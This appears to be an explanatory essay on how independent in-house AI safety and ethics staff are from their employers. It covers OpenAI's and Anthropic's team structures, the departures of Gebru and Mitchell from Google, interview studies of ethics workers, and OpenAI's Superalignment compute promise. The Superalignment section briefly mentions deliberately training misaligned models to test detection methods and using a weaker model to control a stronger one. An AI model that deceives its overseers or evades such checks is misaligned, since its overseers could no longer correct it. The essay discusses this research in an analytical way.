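# In-house AI safety teams: their independence from their employers and their own interests

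## Who the safety staff are and what independence means

In-house AI safety staff are employees of an artificial intelligence developer whose job is to study, test for or reduce harm from its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all employ them. At OpenAI, they number about 200. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* records a breakdown of the groups given by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of the company's board. Safety staff depend on their employer for pay, computing power and access to the models, but acting on some of their findings will cost the company money, for example by delaying a launch, weakening a product or ending a training run. They may come to want different things from their employer, and may or may not be able to act on that.

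### The kinds of staff

Alignment researchers try to make models pursue what their makers intend. They train models, test them for deception and other unwanted behaviour, and publish papers. They usually report to someone on the research side. Jan Leike led safety research at OpenAI until May 2024 and is now a senior figure at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* names him as the manager of Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's model policy research team.

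Dangerous-capability evaluators test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or speed up AI development itself. OpenAI calls this work "preparedness". According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company advertised for a head of preparedness to develop threat models, run capability evaluations and set risk thresholds. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do.

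Policy and safeguards teams, the safety staff who work closest to the product, write the rules for a model's behaviour and build the systems that enforce them. OpenAI's model policy team develops the "model spec", the company's written account of how its models should behave. *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team* describes a group working on monitoring and on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). The group works alongside a larger Safeguards organisation that maintains the user policies and builds the safety mechanisms for released models.

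Security staff, who usually report to a chief information security officer, protect the developer's systems, secrets and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and intrusion. The weights are also the company's main commercial asset, so good security benefits both the employer and the public more often than delaying a launch does. Security staff also investigate leaks, which can bring them into conflict with safety colleagues who have talked to outsiders.

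The two companies have different reporting lines. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became Vice President of Research and Safety. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary newsletter, adds that Glaese reports to Chen. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as the change took effect, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Chen argued that safety work should have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than one that reports directly to top management.

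The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. According to a company statement in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI's research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks.

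Anthropic has moved its evaluators away from the model-building side. The Frontier Red Team belongs to the Anthropic Institute, which co-founder Jack Clark leads as Head of Public Benefit, according to Anthropic's announcement of the institute. Another group reviews the company's risk reports. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a member of that group described its mandate under an earlier version of the company's safety policy. Internal teams gave feedback on each report, but the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then made the decision, so the reviewers had no veto.

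### Differences of judgement and separate interests

Suppose a developer asks a new model 100 questions about making a dangerous pathogen, and the model gives useful help on eight. A researcher and a manager see the same results. The researcher thinks a determined attacker would get more help by spending weeks coaxing the model, and puts the chance of a serious misuse at 1 in 100. The manager thinks any good textbook covers those eight answers, and puts the chance at 1 in 10,000. Both would hold the model back if the chance were above 1 in 1,000, so only the researcher wants to delay the launch. This is a difference of judgement that more work can settle. Biologists can compare the answers with the textbooks, and testers can spend weeks trying to coax out more help.

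Suppose they have done the work and agree on 1 in 1,000. The manager's bonus depends on a launch this quarter. The researcher has no such bonus, and outside colleagues will read the safety report with her name on it. She still wants to delay the launch he wants, and more testing won't resolve their disagreement. She has a separate interest from his, meaning something she stands to gain or lose, or cares about, that leads her to choose differently on the same facts.

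Let *p* be the probability of a serious misuse, *B* the benefit of release and *H* the harm if the misuse happens, with *B* and *H* measured by what matters to the person deciding. Release looks worthwhile to that person when *B* is greater than *p* × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is below *B*/*H*. People can disagree about release because they judge *p* differently or because their separate interests give them different values of *B*/*H*. If they agree on *p* but have separate interests, the manager's threshold might be 1 in 100 and the researcher's 1 in 10,000, with the agreed value of *p* in between.

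Conscience counts as an interest under this definition. Someone who gives more weight to the deaths of strangers than the company does has a larger *H*, and will insist on a lower risk even with no money at stake.

In practice, disagreements about facts are rarely separate from conflicts of interest, because what people want affects what they believe. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, distinguishes two ways a financial stake can do damage. It can bias a safety evaluation, so that the evaluator honestly reaches a convenient answer. It can also lead an evaluator who sees the facts accurately to prefer what benefits a shareholder over what benefits the world. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character, so he was also writing about his own position. Outside observers can't distinguish the first kind of damage from an ordinary difference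 of judgement.

Bloomberg Businessweek reported an episode similar to the invented one. In mid-February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that without the right safeguards the model could help someone create bioweapons. Staff who fully share their company's aims could give such a warning, so not every objection from safety staff is evidence that their interests differ from the company's.

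### Four sources of separate interest

Pay mostly gives safety staff a reason to side with their employer. The preparedness job at OpenAI carried base pay of up to $555,000 a year (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*), and a person on such a salary has a good deal to lose by making trouble. Carlsmith points out that cash alone can have this effect, though shares add to it. But rival developers pay well too. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for that post, and Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. This competition for staff weakens any one company's hold on them, but it weakens the industry's hold much less, since the next well-paid job is also at a company building frontier models.

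Concern for career and standing can draw safety staff toward their employer or away from it, depending on whose approval they want. Promotion and early access to unreleased models come from the employer. Respect among safety researchers comes partly from people who work elsewhere, and those people can turn against a company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes prominent figures in the field breaking with Anthropic before its stock market listing in November 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic employee with friends in that circle now loses standing among them by staying, but would have lost little or none a few years earlier.

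People most readily associate moral commitment with dissent. When Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026, he wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* reads this as suggesting that the company had drifted from its founding principles, though Sharma said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society. Moral commitment can also lead people to join. Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic even though he thinks that the technology it and its competitors are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. A person who believes that a careful company at the frontier is better than none has a moral reason to want that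 company to win.

The growth of one's own team is the least discussed of the four. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would reassign more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). The head of a safety team gains staff, computing power and influence when management takes the danger seriously, and so has some reason to describe it as large. But the money for those engineers comes from selling models, which is a reason not to describe the danger as so large that the company should stop. This is an inference from incentives, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic's team exaggerated or softened anything.

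### Agents, capture, and the choice between leaving and complaining

In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal hires an agent to act for them, but the agent has their own aims and knows things the principal doesn't. The principal can't fully check the agent's work, so the agent can put their own aims first. A manager who lacks the training to assess an evaluation of biological risk has this problem with the evaluator. The usual remedies are monitoring and pay that depends on results. Neither suits safety work very well, because accidents that never happened are harder to count than launches.

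In safety work it is also unclear who the principal is. The employment contract makes the researcher an agent of the company. But the company tells the public that its safety staff protect everyone, which makes the public something like a second principal, though one without the power to hire, pay or inspect. A researcher who holds up a launch against the chief executive's wishes may be failing the company and serving the public. An interest separate from management's is therefore not a defect in itself, because an overseer who wants exactly what management wants can inform management but will not restrain it.

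Capture, an idea from the study of government regulators, is the process by which an overseer comes to share the aims of those it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to acquire regulation and turn it to their own benefit. Later writers added slower mechanisms, such as reliance on the industry's information and the hope of a job there. In-house staff face all of these from their first day. In the discussion below Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee who holds shares wrote that they hardly affect his decisions, and that his social surroundings, his stable high-status job and the appeal of having inside knowledge influence him much more. Another participant replied that not noticing an influence is weak evidence of its absence. That seems right, and it applies to the social pressures as well, because someone whom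 colleagues have gradually won over will experience the change as having learned more.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) says that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or complain from within (voice). Loyalty makes people put off leaving, which gives complaints time to work. Exit and voice can undermine each other. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, whose most demanding customers moved their goods to lorries when service was poor. The railways lost the people who would have complained loudest, and because the state covered the losses, management learned nothing from their departure. Yet a complaint has little effect when everyone knows that the complainer has nowhere else to go.

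Safety researchers have plenty of other places to work, so the railway example should worry anyone who relies on them as a check. The developer that most needs objectors may be the first to lose them. Two of Hirschman's other points also apply to AI. He observed that people cannot fully leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. A researcher who resigns still has to live with the company's models, so staying to prevent something worse looks reasonable, perhaps for too long. He also drew on an account of the officials who doubted the Vietnam War under President Johnson. The administration gave them a recognised role as in-house critics, and their objections became predictable and therefore easy to discount.

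### Five tests of independence

Independence is the ability to reach, report and act on a judgement without the consent of those it is about. It is a separate matter from interest. A researcher may badly want to stop a launch and have no means of doing so, and another may have every formal protection and agree with management about everything. Interests are hard to observe, but arrangements leave traces in contracts, organisation charts and company policies. Five questions bring them out:

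1. Who appoints the person? Executives who choose their own overseer can choose an agreeable one.
2. Who can remove the person, and on what grounds? An overseer who expects dismissal for an unwelcome finding may never write it down.
3. Who pays? This covers the budget and computing power of the team as well as salaries, since a company can starve a team without dismissing anybody.
4. Who controls information? Evaluators can only judge the models, logs and plans that someone lets them see.
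5. To whom may the person report? The answer may be a line manager only, or it may include the board, a regulator or the public.

OpenAI's arrangement of July 2026 does poorly on the last question unless safety staff have some route around Glaese and Chen, because safety findings ordinarily go through the executives responsible for building the model. Chen defends the change on the fourth question, arguing that people who sit with the developers learn of problems sooner. Integration may well give safety staff more information but less independence, which is not obviously always a bad tradeoff. Amodei has called for independent auditors with "employee-like access" to AI companies, in an attempt to get both information and independence.

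### Two opposing starting points

On one view, a frontier developer is an ordinary profit-seeking company, whatever its charter or founders promise, and its staff will act accordingly. Training a leading model takes sums that only investors and large technology companies can supply, and they expect a return. A developer that gave up profit for safety would lose its funding to a less scrupulous rival, so only companies that kept putting profit first remain at the frontier. Their staff learn which proposals go nowhere and stop making them without being told to, and they protect their salaries and future influence. This prediction is strongest for staff who work on regulation, because a good proposal may bind their employer, and weaker for technical researchers, because customers also want models that behave well.

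Anthropic is the obvious test case because its founders left OpenAI largely over safety. It now has more than 5,000 employees. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading and has since fallen towards $1 trillion. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A company spokesperson responded that Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety.

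The opposing view is that safety staff have leverage because talent is scarce. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that many people in these companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear their staff will conclude they are working for the bad guys. Such a company has to listen when employees object, and more so when they resign and speak in public. There is also some testimony that work inside one company influences people at others. In *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a member of Anthropic's safeguards staff recalls that Anthropic's actions meaningfully influenced him when he worked at Google DeepMind.

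Wiblin's own recent example only partly supports this view. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill that, as he read it, would have made it very hard for any government to halt a dangerous training run. After fierce criticism online, the company said it would rewrite the part overriding state laws, but as far as he could tell, the change would not let states stop a model. Most of the pressure he describes came from outside the company, and he was still urging Anthropic's employees to speak up.

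The two views are easiest to tell apart when safety staff want caution that would hurt the company's business and that its leaders do not already want. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks looks commercially harmful. But Amodei announced it himself, and OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its own next model, so neither company had to fall far behind the other. Restraint that management chooses is compatible with either view.

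## Google's Ethical AI team and the interview studies of ethics staff

In November 2020 Google told members of its Ethical AI team to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, systems that learn from enormous amounts of writing to produce text. The team's leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had co-written the paper, and by the end of February 2021 neither worked at Google. Their field, usually called AI ethics or responsible AI, deals mostly with harms such as discrimination rather than with catastrophe. Researchers have also interviewed people in similar jobs at other companies, which provides evidence about the ordinary working life of in-house critics beyond this one famous dispute.

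### The paper and the order to withdraw it

Gebru was known for research showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that the Ethical AI team had nearly fallen apart two months after she arrived, but had since grown to about 12 people. She saw the funding for new staff as a sign that Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, was starting to support the work. Other teams kept asking for help. But she thought that some vice presidents did not respect the team's expertise, and that public relations and policy staff had watered down its earlier results.

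Gebru wrote the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with other Google researchers and with outsiders including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises four risks of large language models described in a draft. Training the models uses a lot of energy, and the benefits go mainly to wealthy organisations. The datasets are too large for anyone to check for racist or abusive text. Work on ever larger models draws effort away from other research. The models' fluent text makes it easy to mislead people. Google had invented the Transformer, the design behind these models, and already used one of them, BERT, in its search engine.

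Gebru and Dean give different accounts of the internal review in emails reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks' notice, and that they submitted it with approval but before the reviewers had commented. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before starting it, and that in two months they had done nothing except ask for updates. She had also sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. Both accounts could be true, since she describes notice of the project and he describes notice of the finished draft.

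Dean said the paper fell below Google's standard because it ignored research on making large models more efficient and less biased. The draft had 128 references. According to MIT Technology Review, it mentioned work on shrinking models and measuring their bias, but argued that this work had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Gaps in a literature review are normally a reason to revise a paper, and Dean didn't explain in his email why the authors couldn't do that.

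*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that in a last-minute video meeting on 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering, told Gebru to retract the paper by 27 November. Gebru asked who had objected and what she could change. Google replied that her manager could read her a confidential document, without telling her who had contributed to it. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page response and sent it on the 27th, asking for a conversation. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the authors' names from it.

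### Resignation or dismissal

Gebru then set conditions for staying. According to Dean, she wanted the name of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and exactly what they had said, and wrote that otherwise she would leave and work on an end date. Gebru says she asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies. She told members to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for acting on them, and to consider what outside pressure might achieve.

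On 2 December Google ended Gebru's employment and cut off her email account. According to VentureBeat, Gebru said that the company's stated reason was an email "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google had told her direct reports that it was accepting her resignation, and she learned the news from them. The next day Dean repeated that she had resigned. According to Fortune (2020), Gebru maintains that Google fired her over the message to the mailing list.

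The two sides dispute whether Gebru resigned, but they agree that she had offered to leave at a date to be settled if Google didn't meet her conditions, and that Google rejected the conditions and chose the date itself. Even on Dean's account, she left sooner than she had offered to. It is much less clear why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. Its commercial interest in language models gave it a motive, but Gebru said that she didn't know what had set off the events and doubted that the paper alone explained them. She had been fighting managers for two years over the treatment of women and Black employees.

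Gebru's standing outside the company brought her wide support. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a protest petition, and VentureBeat (2020) reported that some researchers were refusing to review Google's papers for conferences. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised to look into what had happened. He wrote that Google had to accept responsibility for a prominent Black woman leaving unhappily. Gebru replied, according to Columbia Journalism Review, that he had not apologised for what the company did to her. She did not get her job back. The paper still came out in 2021. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists four authors, one under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell", while the draft had more.

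### Mitchell's dismissal and Google's changes

Mitchell stayed on after Gebru left and said publicly that Google owed Gebru an apology. In January 2021 the company locked Mitchell's account, saying its security systems had detected thousands of files being transferred to outside accounts. The press reported that she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. On 19 February Google dismissed her, saying a review had found that she broke its code of conduct and security rules several times, including by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

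Language Log attributes both departures to the review of the paper and omits the reason Google gave for Mitchell's. If Mitchell did copy files to document a colleague's mistreatment, Google had both a rule to enforce and a reason to want her gone. An outsider can't tell which of them led to her departure. OpenAI's later dismissals of safety staff raise the same difficulty.

That February Google put Marian Croak, an engineering executive, in charge of its responsible AI research. Dean told staff that the company would change how it handled some departures and would consider diversity goals when reviewing senior executives. These measures addressed how Gebru left more than the power to stop a paper. The Verge Today (2020) describes a "sensitive topics" review that required employees to consult the legal, public relations and policy teams before examining Google's own services for bias. Google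 had introduced it earlier in 2020, before the dispute. Under such a rule, researchers can't report on a product without involving people whose job is to protect the company.

Gebru wanted labour and whistleblower protection for companies' ethics researchers, outside oversight of the companies, and more research that doesn't depend on corporate money. Without those, she said, ethics staff risk doing what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work, which hides a problem without changing anything. Gebru did not conclude that companies should stop employing ethics researchers.

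### Three sets of interviews

Interview studies are a better guide to how these jobs normally go than a dispute that makes the news. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studied the people at technology companies who "own" ethics, meaning that they are responsible for it. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) asked practitioners what helped or hindered their work and what they wanted instead. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) looked at how ethics staff get things done inside companies that have already published ethical principles.

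| Study | People interviewed | Method | Limits of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people at companies with over 1,000 employees: 15 team leaders or principals with ethics duties and 2 outspoken employees | Interviews alongside fieldwork at industry meetings and a reading of texts | All from companies based in California or with sizeable offices there |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations; 15 had official roles and 11 volunteered their time | Interviews in late 2019, mostly of 60 to 90 minutes, then a workshop | Recruited through recommendations; 21 worked in the United States; no pure researchers |
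| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mainly current or former ethics staff, with 4 machine-learning workers for comparison | Interviews of 30 to 70 minutes, plus about 40 hours at talks and other events | Over 150 people approached; 24 of the 25 had graduate degrees |

None of these studies used a random sample, and fear probably shaped who took part. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four who agreed refused to be recorded. The most tightly controlled staff may therefore be missing, while people with a grievance may have been keener to talk. The interviews are good evidence that certain problems exist and of how they work, but they can't show what share of companies have them.

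### Responsibility without authority

The three studies describe much the same problem. A company makes someone responsible for whether its products do harm, but doesn't give that person the power to change or stop a product.

The people whom Metcalf and colleagues interviewed mostly traced their jobs to outside pressure, which had grown after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in political campaigns. The company responds by hiring someone, who gets only the powers that the legal, policy, research and product teams don't already hold. Product managers still make the decisions about a launch, and they control the schedule and much of the money. One of the ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would back her team when it got in the way of a launch.

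Very few of the colleagues in these accounts were hostile. Most agreed that ethics mattered but said there wasn't time for it before the launch. Product teams often made this worse by consulting the ethics staff only after training a model, when the choice was between a rushed repair and a missed deadline. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the business for racial bias several times. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers whether their firms had a responsible AI team. Six answered, and only one had heard of such a team. The sample was tiny and drawn from the researchers' own contacts, but it suggests that some ethics teams were unknown to the people they had to influence.

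A person in this position still carries the blame. An interviewee whom the researchers call Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company, but left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before or after a launch and then had to become a whistleblower with no protection. Several participants mentioned Gebru as proof of the danger, particularly for people from marginalised groups. Her dismissal had shown staff at other companies what might happen to them if they objected.

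At the workshop that Rakova and colleagues held, several groups of participants proposed that people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, should be able to veto an AI system, with no other consideration overriding the decision. The participants were enthusiasts who had chosen to come, so the proposal is evidence of what practitioners thought they lacked, not of how a veto would work. A company that gave every employee a veto would release very little. A veto for one committee is more realistic, though its value would depend on who appoints the members.

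### Persuasion, metrics and reorganisations

Staff who can't give orders have to persuade their colleagues. Dave used to find out who on a team had the most influence and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another interviewee described having to message engineers often enough to get the work done but not so often that they resented it. Rakova and colleagues heard of someone who circulated screenshots of bad algorithmic results to win allies, and of others who asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out.

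Ali and colleagues call these people "ethics entrepreneurs". They sometimes succeed, which is evidence that ethics teams are not purely decorative. But they tend to work with teams that welcome them and sometimes give up on those that don't. The scrutiny a product gets therefore depends partly on how receptive its engineers are, and the riskiest products may not have the most receptive teams. Ethics staff also rely on senior supporters, who can be bypassed. Gebru believed that her manager, Samy Bengio, had been protecting her, and she said the decision to remove her bypassed him.

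Ethics staff also struggle to find evidence that will persuade people. Many technology companies have a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, that every team tries to raise. Suppose an ethics researcher proposes a change that will reduce harassment on a social network but cut the time people spend there by 1 per cent. A manager will see the loss within a week. The benefit might be that fewer people leave the network over the next two years, which is hard to prove in advance and harder to attribute to one change. An intern at a company that depended on engagement told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost the company more money than restricting it, and that he never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

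Ethics staff describe their work in terms of product quality and business metrics. One of them told Ali and colleagues that she rarely uses the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offers to help teams make a better product. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had to express their work in terms of clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left. Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having no metrics. Performance reviews often didn't cover the work at all, and volunteers struggled to explain it to their reviewers.

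Presenting an ethical concern as a product improvement works when the ethical product is also the better one. A speech recogniser that fails for some accents works badly, so its makers will probably want to fix it. But several people told Ali and colleagues of a case in which the right answer was not to use AI at all, and nobody can present that to a product team as an improvement to its AI. Staff who succeed by translating concerns in this way will tend to raise the ones that translate well, and the objections most damaging to the business may go unraised without anybody suppressing them.

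Metcalf and colleagues take this argument further. They identify three beliefs that ethics staff share, at least in part, with the industry they are supposed to correct: that talented engineers are best placed to judge, that social problems have technical fixes, and that the market limits what a company can do. They worry that ethics work that accepts these beliefs becomes checklists and software tools, which can give the impression that ethics has been dealt with. This worry is reasonable, but their standard is demanding, because a checklist that catches a biased dataset does some good even if the wider economic system stays the same. The interviewees in the later study took a more practical view. They thought a checklist was useful when it brought in expert reviewers, and pointed to privacy and security as fields where formal checks had become normal. At a few of their companies, a mandatory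 assessment early in development could already send a sensitive project to a committee for approval.

Frequent reorganisations undo much of what ethics workers achieve through persuasion. Software companies move teams around as priorities change, and the same intern had three bosses in a three-month internship. With each move, an ethics worker can lose a sympathetic manager and the colleagues who remember what earlier teams tried. Those whose influence depends on relationships have to start again, even when nobody intended to weaken ethics work. An engineer with a formal place in the launch process loses less, because the process is still there after the move.

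### Safety staff at frontier developers

All three studies appeared by June 2023, and their subjects did not test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The companies were also larger than most AI developers. Those in the study by Ali and colleagues ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. How far the findings apply to in-house AI safety teams depends on the mechanism behind each one.

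Of the problems described in the interviews, the damage done by reorganisations probably applies best to frontier developers. OpenAI's reshuffle of its safety teams in July 2026 could break up working relationships in the same way. Frontier developers have more formal procedure than most of the companies in the interviews, which should soften the effect, because an evaluator does not have to persuade a product manager to run a test that the company requires before a release.

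Required tests give safety staff a hearing, which many of the ethics staff lacked, but not necessarily authority. Anthropic's internal reviewers had a milder version of the ethics staff's problem, since they had no veto but the people with the power had to read their objections.

The problem with metrics changes more at frontier developers. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen measures the danger itself, so nobody has to translate the result into a business metric such as clicks. But engineers in the older interviews who were given a tool for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, and often no one could tell them. Frontier developers face the same question about dangerous capabilities. Where management sets the passing score, safety staff can measure a danger well and still have no say in what the company does about it.

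The ethics staff complained mainly that executives approved of their work but gave it no priority, whereas the heads of several AI developers say in public that their own products could be catastrophic. This should make it easier for safety teams to get staff and computing power. It is less clear that it helps someone who thinks the chief executive has misjudged the danger, since the chief executive can claim to have considered it already.

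Rakova and colleagues excluded people who only do research, so their findings apply better to policy and safeguards teams than to alignment researchers. Alignment researchers may have more bargaining power, but Gebru also led a research team and had an international reputation and thousands of supporters. An alignment researcher who wants to publish evidence that her employer's main product is dangerous may, like Gebru, need approval from managers who don't want it published.

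## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its promised computing power

Alignment researchers depend on their employers for computing power, or "compute", as well as for permission to publish. Training and testing large models takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies own the most capable models. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a large amount of compute for a new safety effort. Ten months later it dissolved the team at the centre of that effort, and people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received close to the promised amount.

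### The announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead the new team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Developers train models partly by having people judge their answers, and OpenAI argued that people will not be able to judge the work of a system far more capable than they are.

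The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, and then run it on a very large scale. The team would use AI systems to help judge the work of other AI systems, and search the resulting model's behaviour and inner workings for problems. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. The plan required a great deal of compute.

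OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. Leike tweeted that this was not a small amount, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

### What 20% could mean

The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the team's share would shrink as the company bought more chips. Informed readers missed this, including the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which told its newsletter's readers that the team had 20% of OpenAI's compute.

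The team itself didn't know how to calculate the 20% figure. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody ever specified whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute to use in the first year, and its total doubled every year after that. The table gives the team's units under each reading, with its share of OpenAI's total in brackets.

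| Reading of the promise | Year 1 (total 100) | Year 2 (total 200) | Year 3 (total 400) | Year 4 (total 800) | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.25%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 |
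| 20% of the growing total | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 |

On the newsletter's reading, the team would get 15 times as much compute as on the least generous ones. It was also somewhat unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to the problem of superintelligence alignment and called the new team its "chief basic research bet". But it also expected many other teams to contribute, so it could count their work towards the 20%. OpenAI got good publicity from the promise immediately and could decide later how much to spend on keeping it.

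### The refused requests

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

Leike explained his resignation publicly. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a "breaking point", according to Fortune (2024). He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, which made its research harder and harder.

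Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI reviewed each team's compute budget every quarter, and that Superalignment's was far below the promised level. They said researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but managers routinely refused this team's requests. According to them, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of the sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

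TechCrunch reported much the same from someone on the team, in a passage quoted in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running summary of the events. That person may also be one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for fear of losing their jobs or the shares they had already earned, and some may have been angry about the team's treatment. But they all agreed that the team had received nothing close to 20% of the July 2023 amount, and Leike had complained about compute under his own name.

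Kahn doesn't say how much compute the team received, or whether other teams' requests were refused as often. If managers were refusing most flex requests from every team, the refusals are better evidence of a chip shortage than of indifference to safety. A shortage would not explain the low quarterly budget as easily, because a company that has publicly set compute aside for one purpose has already decided that its other work should absorb a shortage.

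Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the promise is read. It did if the team was supposed to have 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing power from the start. If most of the computing power was to come in the fourth year, OpenAI has until July 2027 to provide it, although the team no longer exists.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike in a reply on social media and wrote that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn took to mean more work on models under development and less theory about future ones. Kahn quotes nothing from their reply about the refused requests.

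The exchange could reflect an honest difference of judgement about which research works. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the Superalignment team had also planned to experiment on existing models. The research that Altman and Brockman preferred also helps the company release its next product, so their stated judgement matched the company's interests.

### Limiting a team without overruling it

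Organisation theorists use "resource dependence" for the power a supplier gains over a group that can't get what it needs anywhere else. Superalignment depended on OpenAI in this way, because an outside donor could have paid for chips but could not have supplied OpenAI's unreleased models to run on them.

A safety team might need 1,000 chips for three months to check whether a method still works on its company's largest model, but be offered only 100. It would then run the experiment on a smaller model and write in its paper that the result may not hold for larger ones. After a year of such refusals, the team may stop proposing large experiments, even though no manager has disputed a finding or forbidden anything and each refusal may have had a sensible reason.

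Too few staff or too little access to models can also limit a safety team's work. A team that can't replace people who leave has to drop projects. Evaluators who get a model a week before its launch can run only the tests they can finish in that time.

Managers who limit a team in this way leave less evidence than managers who overrule one. Google's order to Timnit Gebru's team to withdraw a paper had a date and left emails that journalists could publish. The refusals at OpenAI became widely known only after both of the team's leaders had left.

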